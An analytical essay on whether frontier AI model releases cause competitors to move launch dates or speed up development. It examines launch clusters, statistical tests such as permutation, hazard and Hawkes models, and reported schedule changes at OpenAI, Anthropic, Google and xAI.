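# Measuring How Competitors Respond to Frontier AI Releases: Launch Dates, Share Prices, Price Cuts and Staffing

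## What it would mean for a release to speed up rivals

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable available when it is released. Only a few companies make them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. When one of these companies releases a new model, the others often launch models, cut prices or move staff soon afterwards. Economists, journalists and AI safety researchers have used launch dates, share prices, price lists, job data and test scores to work out whether the release caused those moves. They usually also want to know whether competition speeds up AI development as a whole, which is a much stronger claim than that rivals reacted.

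Four launches within 25 days show why the two are hard to separate. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, announced a new model on 17 November 2025 in *Grok 4.1* (2025). Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) announced Google's new flagship a day later in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, according to the *Claude Opus 4.5* entry in the public model database of Epoch AI, a research group. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December (*Introducing GPT-5.2*, 2025).

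Observers quickly interpreted this as cause and effect. S&P Global (2026) wrote that Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry of model announcements", first Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2. Swagath (2025), in *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.2 improvements*, wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had decided to speed up development in response to Gemini 3. Swagath's claim about development could be false even if S&P Global's claim about announcements is true.

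The launch dates alone prove only the order of the releases. Gemini 3's release cannot have caused Grok 4.1, which came out a day earlier and which xAI had been sending in early builds to a growing share of live users since 1 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives the model's identifier as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". The last eight digits look like a date, 1 November 2025. The post does not explain them, but if they mark the day Anthropic fixed that version, the model existed 17 days before Google launched Gemini 3. OpenAI denied that Gemini 3 was the reason for GPT-5.2's timing, and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that outside testers had already had the model for several weeks.

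So the other three models would probably have been built without Gemini 3. It may have moved the launch dates of two of them by days or perhaps a few weeks. Whether four launches in 25 days is unusual depends on how often these companies normally launch models.

### Responses, launch shifts and speed-ups

A rival response is a change in a competitor's conduct that would not have happened without the release in question. Even a small change counts. Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.5 includes a test score of 56.7% for Gemini 3, which Anthropic measured itself when that model had been public for six days. Somebody at Anthropic presumably put aside other work to run that test. A larger possible response is the "code red" that Altman declared on 1 December, when, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, he told employees to put off plans for advertising in ChatGPT and work on improving the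 models.

Two kinds of response matter most here. In a launch shift, a rival puts out a finished or nearly finished model earlier than planned. In a development speed-up, new capabilities come into existence earlier than they otherwise would, whatever the launch dates. Each is a difference between two dates, one from the world in which the release happened and one from the world in which it did not. If $L$ is the day on which a company launches a model and $C$ is the day on which a model of that capability first exists, then

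$$\text{launch shift} = L_{\text{no release}} - L_{\text{release}}, \qquad \text{speed-up} = C_{\text{no release}} - C_{\text{release}}.$$

Suppose company A launches a strong model on 18 November, and its only rival, company B, has already finished its own model. The dates in this example are invented.

| Company B's calendar | If A releases nothing | Launch shift without speed-up | Speed-up without launch shift |
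|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes its current model | 1 October | 1 October | 1 October |
| Launches it | 15 December | 24 November | 15 December |
| Finishes its next model | 1 June | 1 June | 1 April |
| Launches that one | 1 August | 1 August | 1 August |

In the third column, B releases its finished model three weeks early. No capability exists any sooner as a result, though the press would call this a race. In the last column, B quietly moves researchers and chips to its next model, finishes it two months early and then spends longer testing it. Launch dates would not reveal this response, because they are the same as if A had released nothing.

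The third column requires companies to have finished models waiting, and sometimes they do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it in March 2023. When Google launched Gemini 3, Hassabis and colleagues published scores for a stronger mode, Deep Think, but held it back for more safety testing. Some commentators suspect that US companies keep trained models in reserve to answer a competitor. A few days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Anthropic overtook it with Claude Opus 5. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that this sequence fits such a strategy but that no public evidence confirms it.

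A launch shift can do harm even without a speed-up. If B gains the three weeks by cutting safety testing, the public gets a less well-tested model. A launch shift can also speed up or slow down later development. Earlier revenue pays for more research, but serving users takes chips that research could use. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

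Even when a company really does put more into research, the gain in time can be smaller than the effort suggests. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies working their way from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that devotes a share $x$ of its computing power to research takes $T(x)$ months, where

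$$e^{\gamma T(x)} = 1 + \left(\frac{0.5}{x}\right)^{1/2}\left(e^{18\gamma} - 1\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\ln 2}{12}.$$

The journey takes 22.1 months at a research share of 25% and 18 months at 50%, so doubling the share saves about four months. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress, and that the company's total computing power doubles every six months, so a slower company reaches the later stages with more chips. Nobody has measured these values inside a real company, and different values would change the saving.

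A release can speed up a rival without speeding up AI development as a whole. Suppose B is a year behind A and closes half the gap in response to A's launch. B has sped up, but the most capable model in the world is still A's, and it appeared on the same day it would have otherwise. To measure the effect on AI development as a whole, $C$ has to be the first day on which any company has the capability.

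### The counterfactual and what hides it

All these definitions depend on what would have happened without the release or without the company, which nobody can observe. People often confuse these two counterfactuals. If Google had merely kept Gemini 3 to itself, its rivals would still have known that Google was a strong competitor with a model on the way. If Google had never existed, its researchers and chips would have gone elsewhere, possibly to those same rivals. Estimating one company's effect requires the second counterfactual, which is much harder to reconstruct.

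Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the launch would affect concrete indicators of "acceleration risk". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this term for the danger that racing leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and accelerated AI timelines. The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI launched without the further delay, so no one could check the first prediction. The definition also combines effects that can occur separately. In the table's third column, for example, safety standards may fall while timelines stay the same.

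Since no one can observe the counterfactual, researchers look for data that can stand in for it. In statistics, identification refers to the conditions under which data can separate a causal effect from other explanations. Four obstacles make identification difficult here, whichever method a researcher chooses.

A common cause is something that affects several companies at once. For example, OpenAI credits Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB200 chips for GPT-5.2's training. If several companies receive a new generation of chips in the same season, their next models may well be ready at about the same time, even if none is reacting to the others.

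Simultaneity means that each company reacts to the other. Google may have timed Gemini 3 with OpenAI's recent models in mind, and OpenAI may have timed GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 in mind. A correlation between their launch dates combines the two influences.

Rivals or investors may also anticipate a release and act before its public date. Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, reported that people were speculating about Gemini 3's performance before it came out, so xAI could in principle have launched Grok 4.1 a day earlier to get in first. Anticipation distorts the simplest comparison, between conduct before and after the release, because part of the effect occurs in the "before" period.

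The last obstacle is the small number of companies and events. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) counts five companies that held the global capability frontier at some point in 2023–2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI). It puts the typical interval between a company's benchmark advances at roughly two and a half to five months. At that pace, five companies produce somewhere between 50 and 90 events in nearly four years. That might be enough for statistics if the events were independent, but they can't be assumed independent when the hypothesis being tested is that each launch depends on the others.

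### Why people argue about it

The dispute is sharpest over Anthropic, which presents itself as focused on safety but also builds some of the most capable models. After it released Claude 3 in March 2024, some people in the AI safety field argued that a strong model from Anthropic would push OpenAI and others to hurry. Others replied that OpenAI's researchers were already working on the next model and would hardly work faster because of Claude, so at most a launch date would move. Some added that a cautious company near the frontier sets safety practices for its rivals to copy. Evidence about launch dates rarely settles the argument, because the first group has to show that rivals sped up development or at least cut testing, while the second already accepts that launch dates may shift.

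Gan's model gives an idea of the stakes if the first camp is right. Three competing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule on research effort would stretch it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. These results are not evidence that competition has this effect, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as scenario inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies in the model would choose the fast pace. The effect of adding another company depends on a further assumption. If the industry's total danger at a given research effort stays the same however many companies share it, each newcomer makes all of them race harder. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual research effort can fall as companies join, although the total risk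 still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers outside the companies have five main kinds of data:

- Launch dates. Epoch AI records the day for each model, and developers publish their own records; Anthropic (2026) gives a release month for each Claude model along with summaries of its abilities and safety tests.
- Share prices, though for a long time these covered few of the companies directly. In late 2025 Google's parent, Alphabet, was the only one of the four launching companies with publicly traded shares. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI's business, went public in June 2026, and Grok 4.5 in July was, as Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) noted, its first model release since. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the subject of CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
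- List prices. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 at $1.75 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $14 per million of output, against $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5.
- Job data, such as advertisements and the career histories that people post online.
- Benchmark scores. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 152, Google's model of 18 November 153, and an OpenAI model from October 151.

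Those three scores are within two points of each other. That could mean the companies are reacting to one another, or that they have similar chips and read the same papers.

Nobody can calculate a launch shift without knowing the date the company originally planned, and companies keep their internal schedules private. Measuring a speed-up requires the date a model was finished, and developers rarely publish even the month, as GPT-4's did (August 2022). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on whether competing companies could agree to slow down, assumes that rivals see a company's progress only after a deployment lag. It shows that a longer lag makes breaking such an agreement more tempting, because the company that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The lag also means that a rival may be reacting to work that is many months old.

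Companies also keep their research budgets by project private, and a stock-market listing reveals only some of their spending. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites Anthropic's filing for third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These are company-wide totals, so they don't show whether Anthropic moved chips to its next model in the week after a rival's launch.

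## Statistics of launch dates

Frontier launches have become much more frequent since 2023. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates 67 flagship launches by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Kimi K3 in July 2026. The average gap between consecutive launches was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

Gaps would shrink like this if the companies were spurring each other on, but also if more companies joined in. In 2026 OpenAI launched every 35 days on average and Anthropic every 29. Together that makes a launch every 16 days, and the other five companies bring the gap down to 8. Segreto thinks the industry's pace comes largely from adding companies' launches together in this way. But this explains the trend poorly, because his own figures show each leading company's gap shrinking about as steeply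 as the industry's. From 2024 to 2026 Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days to 29 and OpenAI's from 103 to 35, while the industry's fell from 29 to 8. Segreto attributes part of the leading companies' speed-up to a switch from saving improvements for an annual flagship to shipping small upgrades, which a company can make only once.

Segreto's list also omits at least one release. He writes that Meta had shipped no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI dates Meta's Muse Spark to 8 April 2026 and scores it close to Google's best model of the time.

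### What counts as a release

The pace of releases depends heavily on which models are counted. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers all 223 public language models in a tracker of ten companies, including 63 from OpenAI. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) counted only mid-tier chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, because they wanted to know how long a scientist must wait for a model that nobody could have tried beforehand. Epoch AI counts a model only if it beats every earlier one on its capabilities index. The investor Tunguz is stricter still, counting only jumps of at least three points on a different index, from Artificial Analysis.

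| Who counted | What counts | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Keenable | Any public language model, ten companies | From one every 17 days to one every 4, over two years |
| Segreto | Flagship text and reasoning models, seven companies | Mean gap of 14 days in 2025, 8 in 2026 |
| Thomas and colleagues | Mid-tier chat models, four companies | Mean wait of 14.5 days from a random day |
| Epoch AI | Models that set a record | Median of about seven weeks at the top, February 2024 to June 2026 |
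| Tunguz | Jumps of three points or more | Median of about 3.5 months since November 2025 |

Epoch AI found 17 leading models after GPT-4, but this total includes models that beat their own company's record, so it overstates how often the lead passed between companies. By Epoch's scores, nine models set records between April 2025 and April 2026, eight of them from OpenAI, counting only the higher-scoring model when two appeared on the same day. The website Globaia, which charts the same index by company, shows the record changing hands 12 times by November 2026. Epoch also doesn't require a new record to be statistically significant. GPT-5.2 took the lead from Gemini 3 by 0.3 points, although the uncertainty on each score is several points wide.

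Only two of the four launches in the November 2025 cluster, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, set a record under this definition. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 152 in one edition of the index but 149.6 in the edition used for the count of 17, because Epoch AI periodically refits all the scores. The lower score puts it below the OpenAI model that led in October.

Other classifications disagree about whether entire companies' releases count as frontier. The calendar in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 29 frontier releases and 36 others, and puts xAI's Grok 4 among the others. On Epoch's index, Grok 4 scored the same as OpenAI's o3, which had been the leader until a month earlier.

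A release can have more than one launch date. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and opened it to developers on 16 April 2025, 117 days later, and a rival could have reacted to either date. Launch dates also vary by region, though this matters less. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU compared with the US, and that Europeans waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app while it was the top-ranked model.

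### How surprising is a cluster?

If the chance of a launch is the same every day, regardless of earlier launches, then launches follow a Poisson process. This produces many short gaps and a few long ones, so the median gap is only 69% of the mean (the factor is $\ln 2$). A median gap of 17 days would therefore imply an average gap of $17/0.693 \approx 24.5$ days, which lies between Segreto's averages for 2024 and 2025.

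The last of the four launches, GPT-5.2, came 24 days after the first, Grok 4.1. Starting from any given launch, the expected number of further launches in the next 24 days is $m = 24/24.5 = 0.98$, and the chance of at least three is

$$P(N \ge 3) = 1 - e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.076.$$

A mean gap of 24.5 days gives about 15 launches a year, each with about an 8% probability of starting such a cluster. Chance alone would therefore produce roughly one cluster a year, or slightly fewer if overlapping clusters count as one.

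| Mean gap between launches | Chance that three or more follow within 24 days | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days (Segreto, 2023) | 2.6% | 0.3 |
| 29 days (Segreto, 2024) | 5.1% | 0.6 |
| 24.5 days | 7.6% | 1.1 |
| 14 days (Segreto, 2025) | 25% | 6.4 |
| 8 days (Segreto, 2026) | 58% | 26 |

Four launches in 25 days is a normal month at the 2026 pace. The 14-day row does not apply directly to November 2025, because a wider definition of a launch also adds launches to the cluster. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Epoch dates to 1 December, would probably count. At one launch every 14 days, the chance that a given launch is followed by four more within 24 days is 9.5%, which implies two to three such clusters a year.

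The weakest assumption is that a company's chance of launching doesn't depend on its own last launch. A company that has just released a flagship usually needs weeks or months before the next. At the opposite extreme, four companies each launch exactly every 98 days, on unrelated schedules. The average gap between launches by any of them is still 24.5 days. After one company launches, each of the others has a 24 in 98 chance of launching within 24 days, so the chance that all three do is $(24/98)^3$, or 1.5%. On this assumption, the cluster should happen once every four or five years. Real companies fall between the two extremes. OpenAI's numbered GPT-5 models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, launched 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days apart.

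Another problem is that people chose these four launches after seeing them. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 on 13 November, four days before Grok 4.1. If GPT-5.1 is counted, there were five launches in 29 days, and the chance of that at the 24.5-day pace is 2.9% instead of 7.6%. I doubt anyone could have said in advance whether to include it.

A less selective check is to compare the median gap between launches with the mean over a longer period. If launches were independent, the median would be about 69% of the mean. Clustering lowers that percentage because it produces many short gaps and a few long ones. Thomas and colleagues report a median wait of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5, or 71%, which looks random. Segreto reports a median gap of 7 days and a mean of 8 in 2026. Independent launches would give a median of about 5.5 days, so these launches look more evenly spaced than random. Neither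 series shows clustering, but both are small, and rounding to whole days matters when gaps are this short.

### Shuffling the calendars

Counting clusters is a crude test. Shuffling calendars, hazard models and Hawkes processes are better, but no published study appears to have applied any of them to frontier launches.

A shuffling test, or permutation test, keeps the spacing of each company's launches but breaks any link between the companies' dates. The researcher picks a measure of closeness, such as the number of times company A launches within a week of company B. The researcher then moves all of A's launch dates forward by the same number of days, wrapping any that run past the end of the study period round to the start, and measures again. After repeating this for every possible shift, the researcher counts how often a shifted calendar is at least as close to B's as the real one. If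 that almost never happens, the calendars are aligned more closely than the companies' own cycles can explain.

The procedure is simple enough to try on Epoch AI's dates. OpenAI launched the numbered GPT-5 models on 7 August, 13 November and 11 December 2025 and on 5 February, 5 March and 23 April 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 on 5 August and 24 November 2025 and on 5 February, 16 April and 28 May 2026. Three of the five Opus launches, which seems like a high proportion, came within a week of a GPT launch, including one on the same day in February.

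The 304 days from 1 August 2025 to 31 May 2026 give 304 possible positions for Anthropic's launch calendar. Across these positions, an average of 1.5 Opus launches fall within a week of a GPT launch. In 47 positions (15%), including the actual one, three or more do. This is well above the 5% threshold that researchers usually use for statistical significance.

Even this figure is sensitive to the period covered and to how the calendar is allowed to slide. Adding the first four days of June, in which neither company launched a model in these series, changes the result to 32 of 308 positions, or 10%. All six GPT launches fell on a Thursday, as did three of the five Opus launches. Most slides would move Anthropic's launches to other days of the week, including Sundays, which makes close matches look rarer than they are. If the calendar slides only by whole weeks, 12 of 44 positions, or 27%,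 match as closely as the real one.

A positive result would show that the two calendars are aligned, but not who followed whom or why. To test who followed whom, the researcher would count only launches that came shortly after a rival's. OpenAI launched second in both August and April, by two days and seven days respectively. The calendars could also be aligned because both companies attend the same conference. Sliding one calendar by no more than a few weeks helps account for such shared causes, because each launch stays in its own season.

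### Hazard models

Medical researchers use hazard models to study how long patients survive, and the same mathematics works for how long a company goes without launching. The hazard is the chance that a company launches today, given that it hasn't launched since its last model. For company $i$ on day $t$ one can write

$$h_i(t) = h_0(a_i)\, e^{\beta R_i(t) + \gamma Z(t)}.$$

$a_i$ is the number of days since the company's own last launch, and $h_0$ is its normal launch rate, which is low just after a launch and rises as the next model becomes ready. $R_i(t)$ equals 1 if a rival has launched in, say, the past three weeks, and 0 otherwise. $Z(t)$ represents anything that affects every company on that day, such as a big conference. The data has one row per company per day, and the researcher estimates $\beta$ by comparing days at the same point in the cycle with and without a recent rival launch.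 If $e^\beta = 2$, a company 60 days into its cycle is twice as likely to launch on a given day if a rival has launched recently.

That would be decent evidence of a launch shift, as long as $Z$ captures the common causes. It wouldn't be evidence of a development speed-up, but the gaps between later launches might give a hint. If a company only launched a finished model three weeks early, its next model is no closer to ready, so the next gap should be about three weeks longer than usual. If the later gaps don't lengthen, either development got faster or the company is shipping smaller improvements, and launch dates don't show which.

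The more serious problem is the amount of data. The usual sample-size formula for these models gives the number of launches needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level:

$$d = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{p(1-p)\,\beta^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of days on which a rival has recently launched. In the best case, $p = 0.5$, detecting a doubling of the hazard takes about 65 launches. Segreto's entire list from 2023 to 2026 has 67. Detecting a 50% increase takes about 190.

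The faster pace of launches in 2026 makes responses harder to detect. If rivals launch every 8 days on average, 93% of days fall within three weeks after a rival's launch, leaving few other days for comparison. At that pace, detecting a doubling of a company's launch rate would take about 240 launches. A researcher could shorten the window to a few days, but then only companies that already had a finished model could respond in time.

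Anticipation would weaken the result further, because a response that comes before the rival's launch falls on a day when $R$ is still 0.

### Hawkes processes

A Hawkes process is a model in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while. The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971, and *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) gives earthquakes and their aftershocks, retaliatory gang violence and chains of stock-market trades as examples. When several streams of events affect each other, the processes are mutually exciting, and this is the version that would fit AI companies:

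$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + \sum_j \sum_{t_{jk} < t} \alpha_{ij}\, e^{-\beta (t - t_{jk})}.$$

Company $i$'s launch rate on day $t$ is $\lambda_i(t)$, and $\mu_i$ is the rate it would have if nobody had launched recently. Each past launch by company $j$, on day $t_{jk}$, raises the rate by $\alpha_{ij}$, and the increase fades at speed $\beta$ (not the same $\beta$ as in the hazard model). The ratio $\alpha_{ij}/\beta$ is the average number of launches by $i$ that one launch by $j$ directly sets off. With a single stream of launches, this ratio is the branching ratio, $a$, and the overall launch rate is $\mu/(1-a)$.

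For example, if launches come every 24.5 days and the branching ratio is 0.3, companies would launch every 35 days without any triggering, and 4 or 5 of the 15 launches a year would be responses. The branching ratio is hard to estimate from so few launches. Even if somebody inside the companies labelled every launch as triggered or not, a 30% estimate from 15 launches would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either side. Real launches have no labels, and a model of five companies has 25 values of $\alpha$ to estimate. *Bootstrap Inference for Hawkes and General Point Processes* (2021) uses simulation to compare the textbook confidence intervals for a Hawkes model with bootstrap ones, which a researcher gets by generating many artificial series and refitting the model to each. Better intervals would at least show the uncertainty more accurately.

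More data wouldn't settle what a positive $\alpha$ means. *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2026) describes how several streams that respond differently to one hidden signal can produce an apparent direction of influence even if no event ever triggers another. For example, if two companies get each new generation of chips in the same month, and one needs four months to turn them into a model while the other needs five, the slower company will always launch a month after the faster one. A fitted Hawkes model would show the faster company exciting the slower one, and not the reverse, even though neither responds to the other.

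The timing of events within a burst can help to distinguish triggering from an outside cause. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) explains that triggered events follow their parent at a characteristic delay, while events caused by an outside rise in the rate occur independently of earlier ones. It compares the fit of two models with the same number of parameters, one in which triggering rises temporarily and one in which the background rate does. This works for long series with many events per burst. Four launches are too few to estimate a characteristic delay, and the outside cause in the chip example has a fixed delay of its own.

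A background rate that changes over time can also make launches look triggered when they were not. The average gap between launches in Segreto's data fell from 38 days to 8, so the rate rose almost fivefold. A model with a constant $\mu$ can only account for the crowded months of 2026 by treating many of the launches as triggered. *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes* (2026) gives an algorithm for detecting mutual excitation when the background rate changes, as a disease's does with the seasons.

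### Bunching without reactions, and reactions without bunching

Some common causes of clustered launches are scheduled events. An S&P Global article credits Gemini 3 with starting the 2025 cluster, but it also notes that Amazon launched its Nova 2 models in the same weeks at re:Invent, its annual conference. Companies set the dates of such conferences many months ahead, so Gemini 3 did not influence the date of re:Invent.

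The Lunar New Year seems to work in a similar way in China. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of launches around the holiday in February 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5, and claims that each company launches then because it expects the others to. That would make the holiday a Schelling point, a choice people converge on without communicating. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Chinese internet use also peaks during the holiday, which would attract every company even if it ignored the others. The paper includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the wave, but it isn't obvious why American companies would time their launches to a Chinese holiday.

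Published methods are harder to classify as a common cause or a response. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. By the end of March 2025, xAI, Anthropic and Google also had reasoning models. If all four companies were building on the same published research, that research was a common cause. But OpenAI's release also showed that the approach worked, and a rival that adopted it for that reason was responding to the release, in a way that could well have sped up development. The launch dates are consistent with both explanations.

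These methods can also miss a real response. A company may delay a launch so that a rival's news doesn't bury it. Under the definitions used here, that is a rival response with a negative launch shift, but it spreads launches out. If a rival's launch makes one company 50% more likely to launch in the following week and another 50% less likely, a hazard model that pools the two will estimate an effect close to zero. The simple Hawkes model can't detect avoidance because its $\alpha$ has to be positive. The fairly even spacing in Segreto's 2026 figures could therefore come from companies keeping to a steady cycle regardless of their rivals, or from companies timing their launches to avoid one another. Estimating a separate effect for each company and each week after a launch would in principle distinguish these explanations, but it would divide a sample that is already too small.

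### A bigger sample: models built on other models

One way around small samples is to study Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of these are derivatives, made by adapting a base model that somebody else has published. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, downloaded the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026. They took the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and kept the derivatives that appeared within a year of their base. After removing likely spam, they had 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models.

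They then ran a regression to explain how many likes each derivative got. The two main variables were the number of days between the release of the base model and the release of the derivative, and the number of other derivatives of the same base released that week. They controlled for downloads of the derivative and its base, and compared only base models from the same month.

Derivatives that came later got fewer likes, and so did those in crowded weeks. The coefficient on delay is −0.0011 per day, so a derivative that came out 100 days later had about 10% fewer likes. The coefficient on crowding is −0.0665, which means about 4.5% fewer likes when the number of competing derivatives doubles. The delay effect was negative in 11 of the 12 months when Liu and colleagues ran each separately, and the crowding effect in 10. (One sentence in their results section links the penalty to shorter release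 timing, which contradicts their own table.)

I don't put much weight on the delay result, because derivatives released later had less time to collect likes. For a base model from December 2024, a derivative made immediately had about 14 months to collect likes before the data was collected in February 2026, while one made a year later had about two. Controlling for downloads removes some of this bias, because downloads also accumulate over time, but probably not all of it. The crowding result is less affected.

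Even if its results are right, the study shows only that being early helps, not whether developers hurry when they see others coming. It builds on Hill and Stein's work on structural biology, which did examine this and found that more promising projects attracted more competitors and that scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. Liu and colleagues have no measure of quality apart from likes, so they can't check whether competition lowers it.

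Adapting a model on Hugging Face is also very different from developing a frontier model. An adaptation can take a few days and cost very little, so thousands of people can respond to a new base model within a week. A frontier company needs months and a huge amount of computing power, and has only a handful of competitors. Its customers can switch to whichever model is best, so a late launch with a better model may still do well. On Hugging Face, competition to adapt a base model starts on its public release date, whereas frontier companies keep their start dates private.

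## Reports that a launch date was changed

Launch calendars record when a company released a model, which may differ from when it planned to. Journalists sometimes learn the planned date from a memo, a public promise or an employee, and can compare it with the actual date. Suppose a company plans to launch on 15 February, a rival launches on 20 January, and the company then launches on 31 January. The rival's release appears to have brought the launch forward by 15 days.

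This simple subtraction needs a correction, because companies often miss their dates anyway. If $P$ is the date that a company planned before the rival's release, the launch shift splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{no release}} - L_{\text{release}} = (P - L_{\text{release}}) + (L_{\text{no release}} - P).$$

The time by which a rival's release speeds up a launch is the number of days the launch came ahead of schedule plus the number of days it would have run late without the rival. Reporters can measure the first part. Nobody observes the second, but it is probably positive more often than not. OpenAI promised adults-only features in ChatGPT for December 2025, but by 11 December it expected them in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) recounts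 that Altman said in December 2024 that the reasoning model o3 would launch "shortly after" its smaller version, o3-mini. It came out 75 days after o3-mini. So a company that launches on schedule after a rival's release may still have hurried.

### What makes a prior schedule credible

A schedule is useful evidence only if somebody recorded it before the rival's release. An employee who says afterwards that the launch was "originally" due later is recalling the old plan and already knows the supposed cause of the change. Even a schedule recorded before the release may include a response if the company had heard about the rival's model by then.

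Vague schedules such as "later this month" don't help much either, because they can leave a range of two or three weeks, which is as long as most of the alleged shifts. A company can't quietly revise a public promise afterwards, but it may have allowed extra time to avoid embarrassment. The best evidence is probably a statement that the final version exists and launch preparations have started, because that depends on the state of the model rather than on someone's hopes for it.

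A report that a launch plan changed also needs to give the reason. In 2026 Altman told staff that OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to, according to The Information. The government would approve access customer by customer. Someone who knew only the original plan and the date of a rival's latest launch could easily have attributed the change to the rival.

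The table below lists five launches that people have described as responses to a competitor, or that happened close enough to a competitor's launch to raise the question.

| Launch | Trigger | Prior schedule | Actual date | Implied shift | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Rumours of an Anthropic chatbot | Chatbots alongside GPT-4, early 2023 | 30 November 2022 | One to four months | Staff got two weeks' notice; executives feared that a rival would be first | Another account has different reasons for the launch |
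| o3-mini | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | End of January; then "~a couple of weeks" from 17 January | 31 January 2025 | None, or a few days | Altman's promise to "pull up some releases"; WIRED's sources | Both public schedules are older than R1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | Later in December, according to unnamed sources | 11 December 2025 | 1 to 20 days | The Verge's report; some staff wanted more time | OpenAI's denial |
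| Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | None known | 24 July 2026 | Unknown | It came eight days later and overtook Kimi K3 | It fits Anthropic's normal spacing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex, same day | Same hour as OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | About 15 minutes | One press report | Neither company had time to react to the other's release |

### ChatGPT and the rumour about Anthropic

The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early that year, along with chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November 2022, executives told staff to instead release a chatbot in two weeks using an older model. Some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. Karen Hao, in her 2025 book on OpenAI, identifies the rival as Anthropic, which was rumoured to be about to release its own chatbot.

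*Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), a Verge history of the chatbot, also describes a rush. It reports that the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the final decision with two weeks of November left, and that the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans. Kim, who worked on the project, recalled that much of the system already existed. OpenAI adapted ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022.

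The accounts differ about the motive. Willison (2025) cites a February 2023 Forbes article on how OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it". Forbes reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products, and returned to it in November when those failed to catch on. That could explain the launch without reference to a rival, but not why the team had only two weeks.

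If OpenAI originally planned to release a chatbot in early 2023, it moved the launch forward by one to four months. This is the longest shift in the table and the only one not prompted by a rival's release. If Hao is right, OpenAI was responding to an expected launch of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which didn't open to the public until March 2023. This complicates the argument that a company can avoid provoking a race by holding its model back, because holding Claude back did not stop the rumour of its launch.

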